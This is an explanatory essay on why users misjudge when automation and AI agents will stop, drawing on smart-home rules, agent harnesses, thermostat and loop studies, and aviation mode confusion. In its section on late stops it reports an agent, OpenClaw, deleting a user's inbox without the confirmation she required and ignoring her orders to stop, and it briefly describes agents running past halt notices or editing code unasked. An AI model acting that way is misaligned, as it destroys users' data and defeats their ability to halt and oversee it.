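# Why users misjudge when an autonomous agent will stop acting

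## What it means for an agent to stop

An autonomous agent is software that acts for someone without asking at every step. The simplest agents switch lights and heaters according to rules a householder has written. Newer ones use a language model to read mail, edit files and run commands. Users often misjudge when an agent will stop. A user of Home Assistant, a home automation program, described such a case on its forum under the title *Once automation is triggered, can it be terminated?* The user had set all the power at home to go off two hours after they left. One day they came back after an hour and switched some devices on by hand, but the power still went off an hour later.

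The software followed its rule, starting a two-hour wait when the user left and cutting the power when the wait ended. The user apparently expected that coming home would cancel the shutoff, as it would have if a neighbour had been doing the job, but the rule didn't include the user's return.

### Rules, events and states

The power cut came from a trigger-action rule, which has the form "if this happens, do that". Smart-home platforms use such rules, as does IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a web service that connects apps and devices. *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) separates triggers into events, which happen at an instant, such as a door opening, and states, which hold for a period, such as the door being open. *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that "it starts raining" and "it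 is raining" create different expectations. Of the eight platforms that Palekar and colleagues examined in January 2019, all accepted events as triggers, but only four accepted states.

An event is over as soon as it happens, so it cannot mark the end of anything that follows. A state does end, but a platform need not do anything when it does. An action with a lasting effect, such as switching on a heater, stays in effect until something reverses it, and many rules include no step to do so.

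Richer rules combine the two kinds. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses the form "IF a trigger happens, WHILE conditions are true, THEN apply an action". In ordinary English, "while" suggests that the action lasts as long as the condition does. Here, the system checks the condition when the trigger occurs and applies the action if the condition holds, and later changes to the condition have no effect. Adding "while nobody is home" to the trigger of the power rule would have changed nothing, because nobody was home when the trigger occurred at departure. The check had to come after the two-hour wait.

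### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text, as Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. Another program, the harness, has to turn that text into deeds. Together they form the agent loop, which has three steps:

1. The model proposes an action, by replying with a request to use some tool: run this command, delete that message.
2. The harness carries the request out, if its permission rules allow it.
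3. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model replies again.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. Someone asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model's first reply requests a test run, and three tests fail. Its second reply requests the contents of two files. Its third requests an edit and another test run, and this time every test passes. Its fourth reply contains a closing sentence and no tool request, and the loop ends.

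A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the request to the last action. The last action may come after the agent's closing sentence, because a command that the agent started in the background can keep running after the conversation ends. Technical documentation uses the word "turn" in different ways. Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop, of which the example has four. Joshi uses it for everything up to the point where the harness hands control back, and calls a single pass a "step". From here on, "turn" means a single pass.

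A stopping condition is whatever ends an action, a rule or a run. Joshi's list for runs includes an ordinary finish, a person pressing Stop, a limit on steps (about 100 in Joshi's own harness), a spending cap, a failure that the harness cannot recover from and a safety stop. Some of these are bounds, which are fixed limits on turns, time, retries or money that end a run whatever the model decides. In Anthropic's example, a bound of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. An ordinary finish happens only when the model stops asking for tools. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not count this kind of exit as a bound, since the model's own output controls it.

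Unlike an ordinary task, which ends when its work is done, a household rule stays active after carrying out its actions. It will run again the next time someone leaves home, unless someone disables it.

### The user's idea of the system

People predict all this with a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, describe it as a representation of the mechanism that users develop to make sense of a thing and use it well. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) defines it more narrowly, for people writing rules, as how they imagine a machine could interpret their instructions. According to Zancanaro and colleagues, a mental model need only represent the core mechanisms. A householder can run a smart home for years without knowing what a sensor sends over the network. But the owner of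 the power rule did not know that the wait, once begun, no longer depended on who was at home, which is more central to how the system behaves.

Users build their mental model of an agent partly from the labels on its controls. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines the software kits that developers use to build agents, uses the term "contract mismatch" for cases where the names and documentation of stop controls lead operators to assume a stronger guarantee than the controls deliver. Operators assume this guarantee even though no formal specification included it.

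### Four meanings of "stop"

Part of the trouble is that the word covers several different requests. Someone who tells an agent to stop may want any of these:

- The current action ends, even if it is only half done.
- The rule or task retires, so that nothing new begins.
- The effects so far go into reverse: the lights return to how they were, the deleted files come back.
- Other programs that have already received part of the work cease as well.

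A human helper who heard "stop" would probably work out which of the four kinds of stopping the speaker meant. Software does whichever ones its designers connected to the control, and one can quite easily happen without the others.

In the power rule example, Home Assistant's controls stop different things. *Turn off automation* disables the rule so that it no longer responds to its trigger. By default it also halts any actions in progress, but the user can clear the "Stop actions" option. The rule is then disabled, but the wait already under way still ends in a power cut. If the wait sits in a script, a stored sequence of actions, *Turn off script* can do the opposite. It ends the sequence where it is and skips the remainder, while the rule that launched it stays ready for the next departure. Neither control restores anything, and the documentation warns that stopping the running actions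 does not undo what the automation already did. A resident can switch the power back on by hand, but the rule can still cut it again the next day. If the rule had also started a robot vacuum, the resident would have to stop the cleaning with the vacuum's own button and halt the wait separately, because the vacuum follows its own program.

Even experienced users disagree about what each control does. When someone on the forum advised the owner of the power rule to turn the automation off, the owner objected that an automation already triggered would keep running. According to the current documentation, turning an automation off also stops its running actions by default. In another thread, *WTH why can't i stop a running automation?*, a user wanted to stop the actions in progress but keep the rule, and learned that this required turning the rule off and then on again because no single command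 did both. Home Assistant's *Toggle automation* control always stops the running actions, with no option to let them continue.

The same separations appear in a software agent. If an agent is tidying a folder and a command runs past its time limit, the harness can kill the command and report this to the model, which moves on to the next file. The action has ended, but the task has not. Joshi found the reverse in Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi built. In a mode that handles one request and then exits, a keyboard interruption in the middle of a 30-second command immediately produced the report "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. Such a change to the world, made after the system has accepted a stop, is a residual effect.

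A user can also reverse an agent's actions without stopping the agent. The owner of the folder can restore a file from a backup while the agent goes on deleting others. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) lets a user cancel a background task that a second agent is doing without cancelling the main agent's turn. Cancellation is less certain to succeed once the request has left the harness. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as quoted in *Airlock* (2026). Cancellation is therefore best understood as a request to end work in progress, some of which may continue.

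### Late stops and early stops

Let *p* be the time when the user expects the agent to stop and *a* the time when it does, with "stop" meaning the same thing in both cases. The stop is late if *a* comes after *p* and early if *a* comes before *p*. Whether a stop is late therefore depends on the user's expectation as well as on the system. The owner of the power rule expected the wait to end on coming home, after one hour, but it ended after two, so the stop was an hour late. For a neighbour with the same rule who wanted the power off that evening no matter what, the stop would have been on time.

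A case involving a software agent called OpenClaw drew wide attention in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. Her screenshots showed her ordering it by instant message to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the computer instead. Yue had expected the agent to pause before the first deletion and to halt when she ordered it to, and it did neither.

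An agent can stop early in one of the four meanings and late in another. Suppose a rule turns on a hall light when someone passes, waits ten minutes and turns it off. A resident disables the rule five minutes in, expecting the light to turn off on schedule. By default, Home Assistant halts the running actions, so the step that turns the light off never runs and the light stays on all night. The actions end too early, so their effect lasts too long. *Why the heck can't I turn off automation groups* describes the opposite problem. A user switched off a group of motion-sensing light rules at bedtime, but the runs already in progress continued, and the lights came back on after a few minutes.

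Zhang and colleagues provide the closest terms in the research on rules. Over-automation is an automated event that happened but should not have, and under-automation is one that should have happened but did not. These terms classify single events, whereas late and early stops concern the end of a stretch of activity, so the two sets of terms do not match exactly. The hall light is a case of under-automation because it never switched off, yet the person lying awake would say that the light had failed to stop.

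Whether an agent stops early, late or on time is separate from whether it completes its task. An agent that fixes the tests and then rewrites the neighbouring code unasked has completed its task but stopped late. One that reaches a limit of twenty turns with the tests still failing has not completed its task, but it has stopped on time if its user chose the limit and remembers it. An agent asked to keep an eye on an inbox stops early if it reads the messages once, summarises them and finishes, even if the summary is faultless. These cases can be hard to tell apart on the screen. Joshi remarks that a run that finished and a run that died look the same unless the harness reports why the run ended.

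### How researchers measure a misjudgement

The usual method is a prediction task, in which researchers show people a rule or a task, ask what will happen, and compare the answer with what the system does. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that would serve as a test item. Bob has two rules: lock the door at 7 p.m., and unlock it when he arrives home. Bob gets home at 8. Is the door locked at 9? A person who takes the first rule to mean "keep the door locked from 7 onwards" will answer yes. The right answer is no, because the system locked the door once at 7, unlocked it at 8, and had no further instruction. The wrong answer shows that the person has read a single event as the start of a lasting state.

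Researchers have tested users' understanding of rules in different ways. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes an online study in which 153 participants predicted the behaviour of ready-made rules. Half of the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes, which lets the researchers separate trouble with a particular bug from trouble with rules in general. Zancanaro and colleagues gave participants eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules for a fictitious smart home, and asked whether the rules would achieve the goal. This is a coarser test, because a participant can correctly answer no for the wrong reason, so in a second study they recorded what people said while working through the task. They also asked participants in the first study to rate their confidence, which helps to distinguish a guess from a settled false belief. A settled false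 belief causes more trouble outside the laboratory, because a person who is sure that the door is locked does not check it. In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) asked people both to interpret existing rules and to write rules that would produce a given behaviour.

For a household rule, researchers can work out the correct answer from the rule and the platform's documentation. A language-model agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so they have to measure what it does. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is given the routine job of checking a server's disk space, memory and load. After its first or second command, the agent receives a notice to halt, either in that command's output or as a message in the conversation, and the researchers count the commands it runs afterwards.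 To tell whether a user misjudged the agent, they would also need to know what the user expected. Three further commands would be a late stop to an operator who expected none, but would not surprise one who assumed the agent would finish its checklist first.

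## What thermostats, program loops and autopilots show about users' expectations

Long before language models acted as agents, researchers were studying how people misjudge when a machine will stop. Three well-documented cases concern a household furnace, a beginner's computer program and an airliner's cockpit. In each, people acted sensibly on a workable idea of the machine, but that idea was wrong about when the machine would stop or whether it already had.

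### The thermostat as a valve

A thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. A simple furnace runs at one speed, so the setting determines when the heating stops, not how fast the room warms. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, called this the feedback theory. Some people interviewed in Michigan instead held what is called the valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap and a higher setting makes the heat come out faster.

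Suppose that a furnace adds 1 °C every 20 minutes and that the house is at 17 °C. Ignoring the heat that escapes, the time until the furnace first switches off is

20 minutes × (setting − 17).

The furnace runs for 60 minutes before shutting off at a setting of 20 °C, and for 180 minutes at 26 °C. The house reaches 20 °C after an hour in both cases, but at the higher setting the furnace keeps running. Someone who holds the valve theory turns the dial to 26 °C to reach 20 °C sooner. They think the dial controls how fast the house heats, but it sets the temperature at which the furnace stops. After that first run, the furnace comes on again whenever the house cools, and keeps the temperature near 26 °C until someone turns the dial down.

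Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, gave Kempton the fullest version of the valve theory. He compared turning up the thermostat to stepping on a car's accelerator. In a cold house he might set it high to get a lot of hot air quickly and then "after a little while turn it off or turn it down". He thought a house stayed at an even temperature because its occupant had found a setting that supplied heat as fast as it escaped. On this theory the thermostat has no stopping condition, so the occupant has to stop the heat.

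People did not easily give up the valve theory. During the interview, Bill recalled that his parents' furnace used to go on and off by itself at night, and he reasoned that some sophisticated thermostats might regulate themselves. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people said they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the dial to heat the house faster. Valves are also much more common in daily life than self-regulating devices, so in Kempton's view nearly everyone can draw on the valve as an analogy.

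Estimates of how many people think like Bill rest on small samples. Of the 12 people Kempton interviewed closely, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three gave part of it. Kempton also cites a Welsh study in which O'Sullivan and McGeevor asked residents of 38 new houses whether turning the thermostat up full would bring a cold house to the desired temperature sooner, and 62% said it would. Gentner and Tenney asked 43 college students in Massachusetts how they would heat a cold house as quickly as possible. Between 24% and 46% would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions about similar devices they had answered first, so some of them may have been choosing an analogy on the spot. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, and suspected that most people combined it with the feedback theory.

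The evidence that the valve theory governs what people do at home is weaker. Princeton researchers had recorded hourly thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses over two years, and Kempton compared two of them. In one, the setting changed when people would be getting up, going out or eating. In the other, someone changed it at least hourly whenever the household was awake, over a range from 16 to 29 °C. The valve theory would lead to constant adjustment, since the occupant has to keep balancing the heat. But Kempton had no interviews with these families, and conceded that a domestic disagreement about the temperature could produce the same record.

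Kempton defended the valve theory as useful, although heating engineers consider it wrong. A person coming in from the cold still feels cold when the air reaches its normal temperature, because clothes, walls and furniture take longer to warm, so setting the dial too high for a while does make them comfortable sooner. In cold weather some rooms lose more heat than the one with the thermostat, and turning the dial up, as the valve theory recommends, is the right response. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel. One informant's husband, who held the feedback theory, argued that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to work harder to reheat the house. He had overlooked the extra heat that a warmer house loses through its walls. Kempton estimated that American households were saving about $5 billion a year by changing their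 thermostat settings. He feared that if everyone adopted the feedback theory, households might lose far more by no longer turning the heat down at night than they would save by turning dials back on time.

The defence of the valve theory depends mostly on the occupant being there. If Bill turns the dial back after an hour, his mistake about the furnace does no harm, but if he forgets or goes out, the furnace keeps running. People hand work to a software agent largely so that they can do something else, which means they aren't there to stop it the way Bill can stop the furnace.

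The thermostat case suggests that some users will mistake a limit on an agent's run for a control over its effort. A user who raises the limit from 20 turns to 60, hoping that the agent will work harder, has changed only when the run must end. An agent stuck at turn 20 can now stay stuck for 40 more turns. The parallel is imperfect, because a furnace always runs until the room reaches the setting, whereas an agent that needs 12 turns will finish in 12 under either limit. Some agent controls also work much as Bill thought a thermostat did. A setting that makes the model reason for longer before each reply does change the amount of work in each turn, and it may be in the same menu as the turn limit. Kempton's percentages describe people who had lived with a thermostat for years, so they can't be used to estimate how many users would confuse the two settings.

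### A loop that seems to watch its own condition

A loop is a part of a program that repeats. In many programming languages the word "while" introduces one, followed by the condition for carrying on:

```
total = 0
while total < 100:
    read the next number
    add it to total
    print total
```

If the numbers are 60, 35 and 25, the program runs as follows:

| Pass | Total when the program checks | Number added | Total printed |
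|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 | 120 |
| none | 120, so the loop ends | | |

The program compares the total with 100 only before each pass. During the third pass the total rises to 120 and the condition becomes false, but the program still finishes the pass and prints 120. Many beginners expect the loop to end the instant the condition turns false, so they would predict only 60 and 95.

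Someone might instead read "while total < 100" to mean that the total will never pass 100. Even a loop that ended instantly could not ensure this, because the program has already added the 25 by the time the total is too high. To keep the total under 100, the program would have to work out the new sum and check it before adding the number.

Bonar (1982), in *Natural Problem Solving Strategies And Programming Language Constructs*, traced the beginners' expectation to how people ordinarily instruct each other. One exercise asked for directions to a junior clerk who would sit in front of a factory's doors on payday and work out the average wage of the workers who came out before a supervisor did. The writer of a typical answer told the clerk to identify a worker, write down the wage and wait for the next worker, and only then to stop when the supervisor appeared. The writer didn't say when to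 look for the supervisor, and a human clerk would not need to be told. Bonar called this kind of condition a "demon", a programmers' word for a process that watches in the background until something happens. English uses "while" in the same way, as in Bonar's example "while you are on the highway, watch for the Northfield sign".

Students kept this habit when they learned Pascal, then a common teaching language. One thought the computer would test a loop's condition as soon as the variable changed, and could not see why it would do so after the loop's last line. Bonar reports that Soloway and colleagues found this "while demon" misconception in about a third of the students in an introductory programming course.

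A larger experiment, reported in *Cognitive Strategies and Looping Constructs* (Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich, 1983), examined where people naturally put the stopping point. Students planned a program that reads numbers until it reaches 99999, then averages them, leaving out the 99999. Among students whose plans showed a recognisable strategy, 82% of novices, 91% of intermediates and 67% of advanced students read a number and then processed it in the same pass. That order calls for a check in the middle of the loop, as soon as the number arrives. Pascal's "while" loop checks at the top, so it suits a more awkward order in which each pass processes the previous number and then reads the next. Half of the students then wrote the program in standard Pascal, and half in a version whose only loop allowed an exit at any point. Those with the flexible loop were more often correct.

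These results show a preference about the order of work but do not measure how many people misread "while". The researchers also could not identify a strategy in the plans of 77 novices, about twice as many as the 39 they could classify. The task itself was also hard for many students. In an earlier study by the same researchers, only 38% of students wrote a correct program for it on the last day of a semester of Pascal, even ignoring syntax errors.

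Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, found such errors in learners from primary school to college and proposed that they all arise because beginners fall back on the assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can interpret what they mean. Some of Kempton's informants similarly pictured the thermostat as a little person who feels the cold and works a switch. Yet this led them to the right prediction, because a thermostat does respond whenever the temperature crosses the setting. Picturing a mind in the machine misleads people about a loop because the loop checks its condition only at one point in each pass.

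More recent evidence suggests that the "while" error is less universal. In *Programming Misconceptions for School Students*, Swidan, Hermans and Smit (2018) tested 145 children aged 7 to 17 at a science museum in Amsterdam, using Scratch, a block-based programming language. One program started a number at 1 and repeated two steps until the number was 3: add 1, then say the number. The correct prediction is "2, 3", but a child who expects the loop to end as soon as the number reaches 3 would predict "2". This error was among the least common of the 11 misconceptions studied. But other wrong answers to the questions on loops and conditions were common, so many of the children who avoided this error had not understood the loop either. The results are also hard to compare directly with Bonar's, because Scratch words the condition with "until" and the children were younger than Bonar's students.

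The most common error in the museum came from a related belief, that an instruction carried out once stays in effect. A program set a total to the sum of two numbers, both zero, then changed the numbers to 4 and 2 and output the total. The answer is 0, because the program did the addition once, before the numbers changed. Of the 73 children who answered, 56% said 6. One explained that "when you change values of these variables total value changes also". People can make the same mistake about a rule that locks the door at 7 p.m., expecting it to keep the door locked afterwards.

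*How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (Eckert and Kautz, 2026) classifies beginners' difficulties, drawing on earlier studies and its own tests and interviews. It still includes the belief that a loop checks its condition constantly, and a matching belief that a program keeps checking an "if" condition and acts as soon as it becomes true. Runestone Academy, a programming textbook site, gives teachers an example of each. In its *Teacher note* on loops that supposedly exit at once, a variable reaches 5 just before the program prints it, and the student wrongly leaves the 5 out. Another note describes students who expect a loop that the program has already passed to start running when a later line makes its condition true.

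In household trigger-action rules, the supposed misconception that "if" waits for its condition is correct. A rule that begins "if the door opens" waits for the door to open, for months if necessary. "While" can mean a single check in such rules, which is even less monitoring than in a Pascal "while" loop, where the condition is checked before each pass. Learning what either word means on one system is therefore a poor guide to what it means on another.

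Eckert and Kautz also doubt that beginners always hold such beliefs firmly. Some may be makeshift guesses at what an unfamiliar program does, and Bonar's student introduced the theory about "while" as a "total guess". Bill also called himself ignorant about thermostats, but he had used his theory for years with apparent success. An explanation at the right moment may correct a guess like the student's more easily than it would correct Bill's theory.

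The loop studies predict that agents will stop later than users expect when a task has a condition for continuing. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete old messages until the mailbox is under 5 gigabytes, and expects the deletions to end at that point. If the agent deletes a thousand messages with each command and checks the size afterwards, the last batch may remove several hundred more than necessary. Spending can likewise exceed a limit that the harness checks only between turns.

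These studies call for caution when applied to agents, because the students were reading or writing in a formal language that fixes when each check happens. An agent's user writes English, and a language model can interpret it, so Pea's hidden mind is no longer entirely imaginary. The model might infer that the user wants to lose as few messages as possible and switch to small batches as the mailbox approaches 5 gigabytes. But it can only do so on its next turn. Once the harness has started a command, an ordinary program is doing the deleting, and it will check the mailbox's size partway through only if someone wrote that check into it.

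### Automation that has already stopped

The furnace and the loop both keep running after the user expects them to stop. In aviation, the more dangerous mistake has often been to believe that automation is still doing a job after it has stopped. The automation in a modern airliner has many modes, each with a different task, such as holding an altitude or a speed. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believe one mode is active but the aircraft is in another.

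In *Pilot Interaction With Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods tested how well twenty airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides much of a flight. The pilots flew a simulated trip with events chosen to show what they thought the system was doing and would do next. They could operate it in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could affect their performance when something unusual happened and time was short. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that more capable automation had changed the nature of mode errors. On simpler machines, people typically erred by doing something that would have been right in another mode. Automation that can change modes without a direct command also leads to errors of omission, in which the crew don't notice the change and so don't respond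 to it.

In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, hoping to descend faster. The target altitude was set above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it stays on but does not control the speed.

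The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to control the speed, but it had stopped doing so, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. At 500 feet above the airport, a glance at the airspeed would have shown 137 knots, exactly the target for the approach, but the speed was falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. At about 200 feet, the crew realized they were too low and too slow. They began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

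Mode confusion was only one cause of the accident. The Board's statement of probable cause also includes the crew's mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the approach. It lists two contributing factors: fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Closer attention to the airspeed would have saved the aircraft even if nobody on board had understood HOLD, but the pilot's mistaken belief made that attention seem less necessary.

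Drivers now face a milder version of the same problem. Lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, can become inactive when, for example, the road markings are poor, while the cruise control continues to manage the speed. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability*, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's position in a Mercedes-Benz with such a system. Half of them first received a short introduction to the symbols on the instrument panel. Most people without the introduction had trouble recognising when lane centring was inactive. Those with it did better, but often could not explain why lane centring had become inactive. Unlike the viewers, a real driver might feel the car begin to drift. However, the researchers' questions prompted viewers to think about what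 the system was doing, and drivers on the road get no such prompt.

A software agent can also stop early without the user noticing. The risk is greatest when the agent's job is to watch for something. If an agent is supposed to report any message from a landlord but its run ends on Tuesday, the user hears nothing on Wednesday whether or not the landlord has written. The aircraft and the car also show that users can miss a partial stop when other functions continue. The autothrottle was still on, and the Mercedes could keep its speed without steering. Similarly, an agent may keep answering questions in chat after a background job it started has failed, and the user may take the replies as a sign that everything is still running.

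Pilots, however, have far more help than most users of agents. They train on their aircraft, a display names the current mode, and monitoring that display is part of their job. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight has none of this, and could take hours to discover a stop that a crew ought to catch in seconds. The delay will usually do less harm, since an unread message is less urgent than a falling airspeed. Training could also do less for users of agents. A pilot can learn that pulling the levers to idle in a particular autopilot mode leads to HOLD, because it does so every time. A language model's runs vary, so experience with one run is a less reliable guide to the next.

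## Rules that start an action and never end it

Bill, the householder who thought of his thermostat as a tap, had to remember to turn the dial back down. A trigger-action rule can switch on a heater for him, but he still has to remember to switch it off unless he writes a second rule to do that. Leaving out the second rule leads to the heater stopping late, even when every part of the system works.

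### Three types of action

Huang and Cakmak divided the actions in such rules into three types. An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing a pot of coffee, takes time and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as switching on a heater, lasts until something reverses it, so only this type can be missing a reversal. Palekar and colleagues point out that adding an entry to a database has no "off" state. They credit Huang and Cakmak with identifying the error of programming one half of a behaviour and forgetting the other.

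Huang and Cakmak also applied the distinction between events and states to triggers, and Andrao notes in *End-User Programming for Smart Educational Devices* that they found users often confused the two. When the action is sustained, that confusion affects when people expect it to end. The rule "if I am home, turn on the heater" could mean that the heater should come on once, when the user gets home, or that it should stay on while the user is home and go off when they leave. People usually decide which is meant by thinking about the rule's purpose. For example, "if it is raining, close the window" has the same form, but few would expect the window to open again when the rain stops. A program that matches triggers to actions has no information about the rule's purpose.

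For *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them* (2023), Mattioli and Paternò collected 204 automations that 34 students thought up for their own homes over a week. The students described each one in everyday language and then filled in a template. They used both "while" and "if" for actions meant to last as long as a condition held. All six uses of "while" had this meaning, including a request for the extractor fan to be on "while the user is cooking". But in the template, the start of a condition counted as an event if the rule had no other event. Under that reading, the fan comes on when cooking begins, and nothing in the rule turns it off.

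Zancanaro and colleagues tested "when" and "while" as replacements for "if", but in their rules neither word ends an action. Wang and Littman (2017), in *Making the Intelligent Home Smart Through Touch-Control Trigger-Action Programming*, observed that the original IFTTT form could not express how long an action should last or what to do when a rule ends. In one of their own designs, the user can attach a duration to an action, and an action without one runs once, instantaneously. They argued that this would expose ambiguities, but presented no user study to show it.

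### Forty minutes at home, thirteen hours of heat

Suppose a rule turns on a 1.5 kW heater when its owner arrives home. The owner arrives at 18:00 and goes out again at 18:40, expecting the heater to turn off. It stays on until the owner turns it off at 07:00 the next day.

Expected use: 1.5 kW × 40/60 hours = 1 kWh

Actual use: 1.5 kW × 13 hours = 19.5 kWh

This assumes that the heater runs at full power throughout. One with its own thermostat would switch on and off and use less.

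The owner expects that leaving will stop whatever the rule started on arrival, but no rule covers leaving. Disabling it at 18:40 would not help either, because the rule had already completed its only action at 18:00.

There are several ways to supply the missing half, and they fail in different circumstances:

| What ends the heating | If the owner leaves at 18:40 | If the owner stays in all evening |
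|---|---|---|
| A second rule: "when I leave, turn off the heater" | Off at 18:40, 1 kWh | Stays on |
| A one-hour timer | Off at 19:00, 1.5 kWh | Off at 19:00, while the owner still wants heat |
| A four-hour timer | Off at 22:00, 6 kWh | Off at 22:00 |
| Nothing until morning | Off at 07:00, 19.5 kWh | Stays on overnight |

The second rule matches the owner's expectation exactly, but only if the system detects the departure. If it relies on the location of a phone whose battery has died, the heater stays on as before. A timer doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it limits the waste in every case, but it sometimes turns the heater off while the owner still needs it.

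### Eight platforms in January 2019

Palekar and colleagues examined whether commercial platforms stop users from making such mistakes as they write a rule. They assembled nine classes of error from earlier research, then checked the interfaces of Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier, in the versions publicly available on 21 January 2019. Two researchers assessed each platform independently, using the same set of example rules, and settled their disagreements by discussion and further checks.

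Each error has one of three ratings on each platform. "Possible" means a user can make the error and the interface does nothing to prevent it. "Prevented" means the interface blocks it. "Not applicable" means the platform lacks a feature the error requires. The table shows the number of platforms with each rating.

| Error | Example | Possible | Prevented | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reversal | Lights go on at 6 p.m. and no rule turns them off | 8 | 0 | 0 |
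| Conflicting rules | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chained rules | One rule sends an email, which triggers a rule about new email | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Two events joined | "If I arrive at work and it is 9 a.m." | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Two states joined | "If the door is open and the light is on" | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11 p.m. while its owner is still out | 3 | 0 | 5 |
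| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Secrecy violation | A rule posts a private message in public | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrity violation | A stranger's Instagram photo switches on a light | 7 | 0 | 1 |

A missing reversal was possible on all eight platforms. Of the 72 combinations of error and platform, the error was possible in 46, not applicable in 22 and prevented in only four, all on Stringify or SmartRules. Stringify showed an error message when a user tried to save a rule that joined two events or two states. SmartRules offered only two forms, "if any of these events" and "while all of these states", so a user could not build such a rule. SmartRules users could still leave an action without a reversal, although the "while" form was available.

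When a platform made an error impossible, it was often only because the platform could do so little. IFTTT, for example, allowed only one trigger per rule, so users could not make mistakes in combining triggers. To prevent missing reversals in the same way, a platform would have to give up control of lights, heaters and locks, which are much of the reason for having a smart home.

The audit covers what the interfaces allowed, so it does not measure how often users forget a reversal or how long the effects last. A forgotten reversal does not always mislead people, but most of the bug classes in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* made rules harder to predict.

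### Why a platform can detect the gap but not close it

Palekar and colleagues classify a missing reversal as automatically detectable but not automatically preventable. Detection is fairly simple because a platform can find a rule that turns on the lights at 6 p.m. and check whether another rule turns them off. But the missing rule is a mistake only if the user wanted the lights to go off automatically, rather than turning them off by hand at bedtime.

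The platform doesn't need to ask what a user meant before refusing a rule that joins two events, because such a rule would hardly ever work for anyone. For example, "If I arrive at work and it is 9 a.m." works only if the person walks in exactly when the clock reaches nine. But if the platform refused every "on" without an "off", it would block rules that do exactly what their users want.

The platform can, however, ask the user whether a rule is missing. Palekar and colleagues suggest comparing a new rule with a large collection of other people's. If many users pair "if someone is in the room, turn the lights on" with a rule for the empty room, the platform could offer the second rule to anyone who writes only the first. Palekar and colleagues also warn that users tire of prompts. In a survey of 447 people by McCall and colleagues, participants did not necessarily see anything undesirable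 in the rule patterns that checking tools flag, which is another reason to limit prompts.

A warning can also be wrong because one home may use several platforms. A Wemo switch, for instance, can be controlled through its own app or Google Home. Palekar and colleagues say this makes it harder to find conflicting and chained rules, since no platform has access to all the rules. The same problem applies to reversals, because the "off" that one app reports as missing may be in another.

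Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, using what residents do by hand. Their software infers that an automation may be missing if people often perform an action themselves, and that an existing one may be wrong if people often undo what it does. An owner who switches off the heater every time they leave is doing the job of a missing "off" rule. If they switch it off a minute after it came on, they more likely never wanted it on. The user helps the software distinguish these cases by naming the device and the action that went wrong, and choosing whether the action should happen more or less often. But the software can learn only from what people do, and on the evening when the owner forgot the heater, there was no manual "off" to record until morning.

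### Where platforms put the ending

In 2019 Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT accepted only events as triggers, so a user who wanted the heater on "while I am home" had to treat arriving and leaving as separate events. This took two rules on IFTTT, which then allowed only one trigger and one action per rule. IFTTT has since added multiple actions in a paid version, but Mattioli and Paternò wrote in 2023 that commercial products such as IFTTT often have no way to say "at the end of a period". Four of their participants' automations needed an action at the end of a state, such as turning on the stove after a shower.

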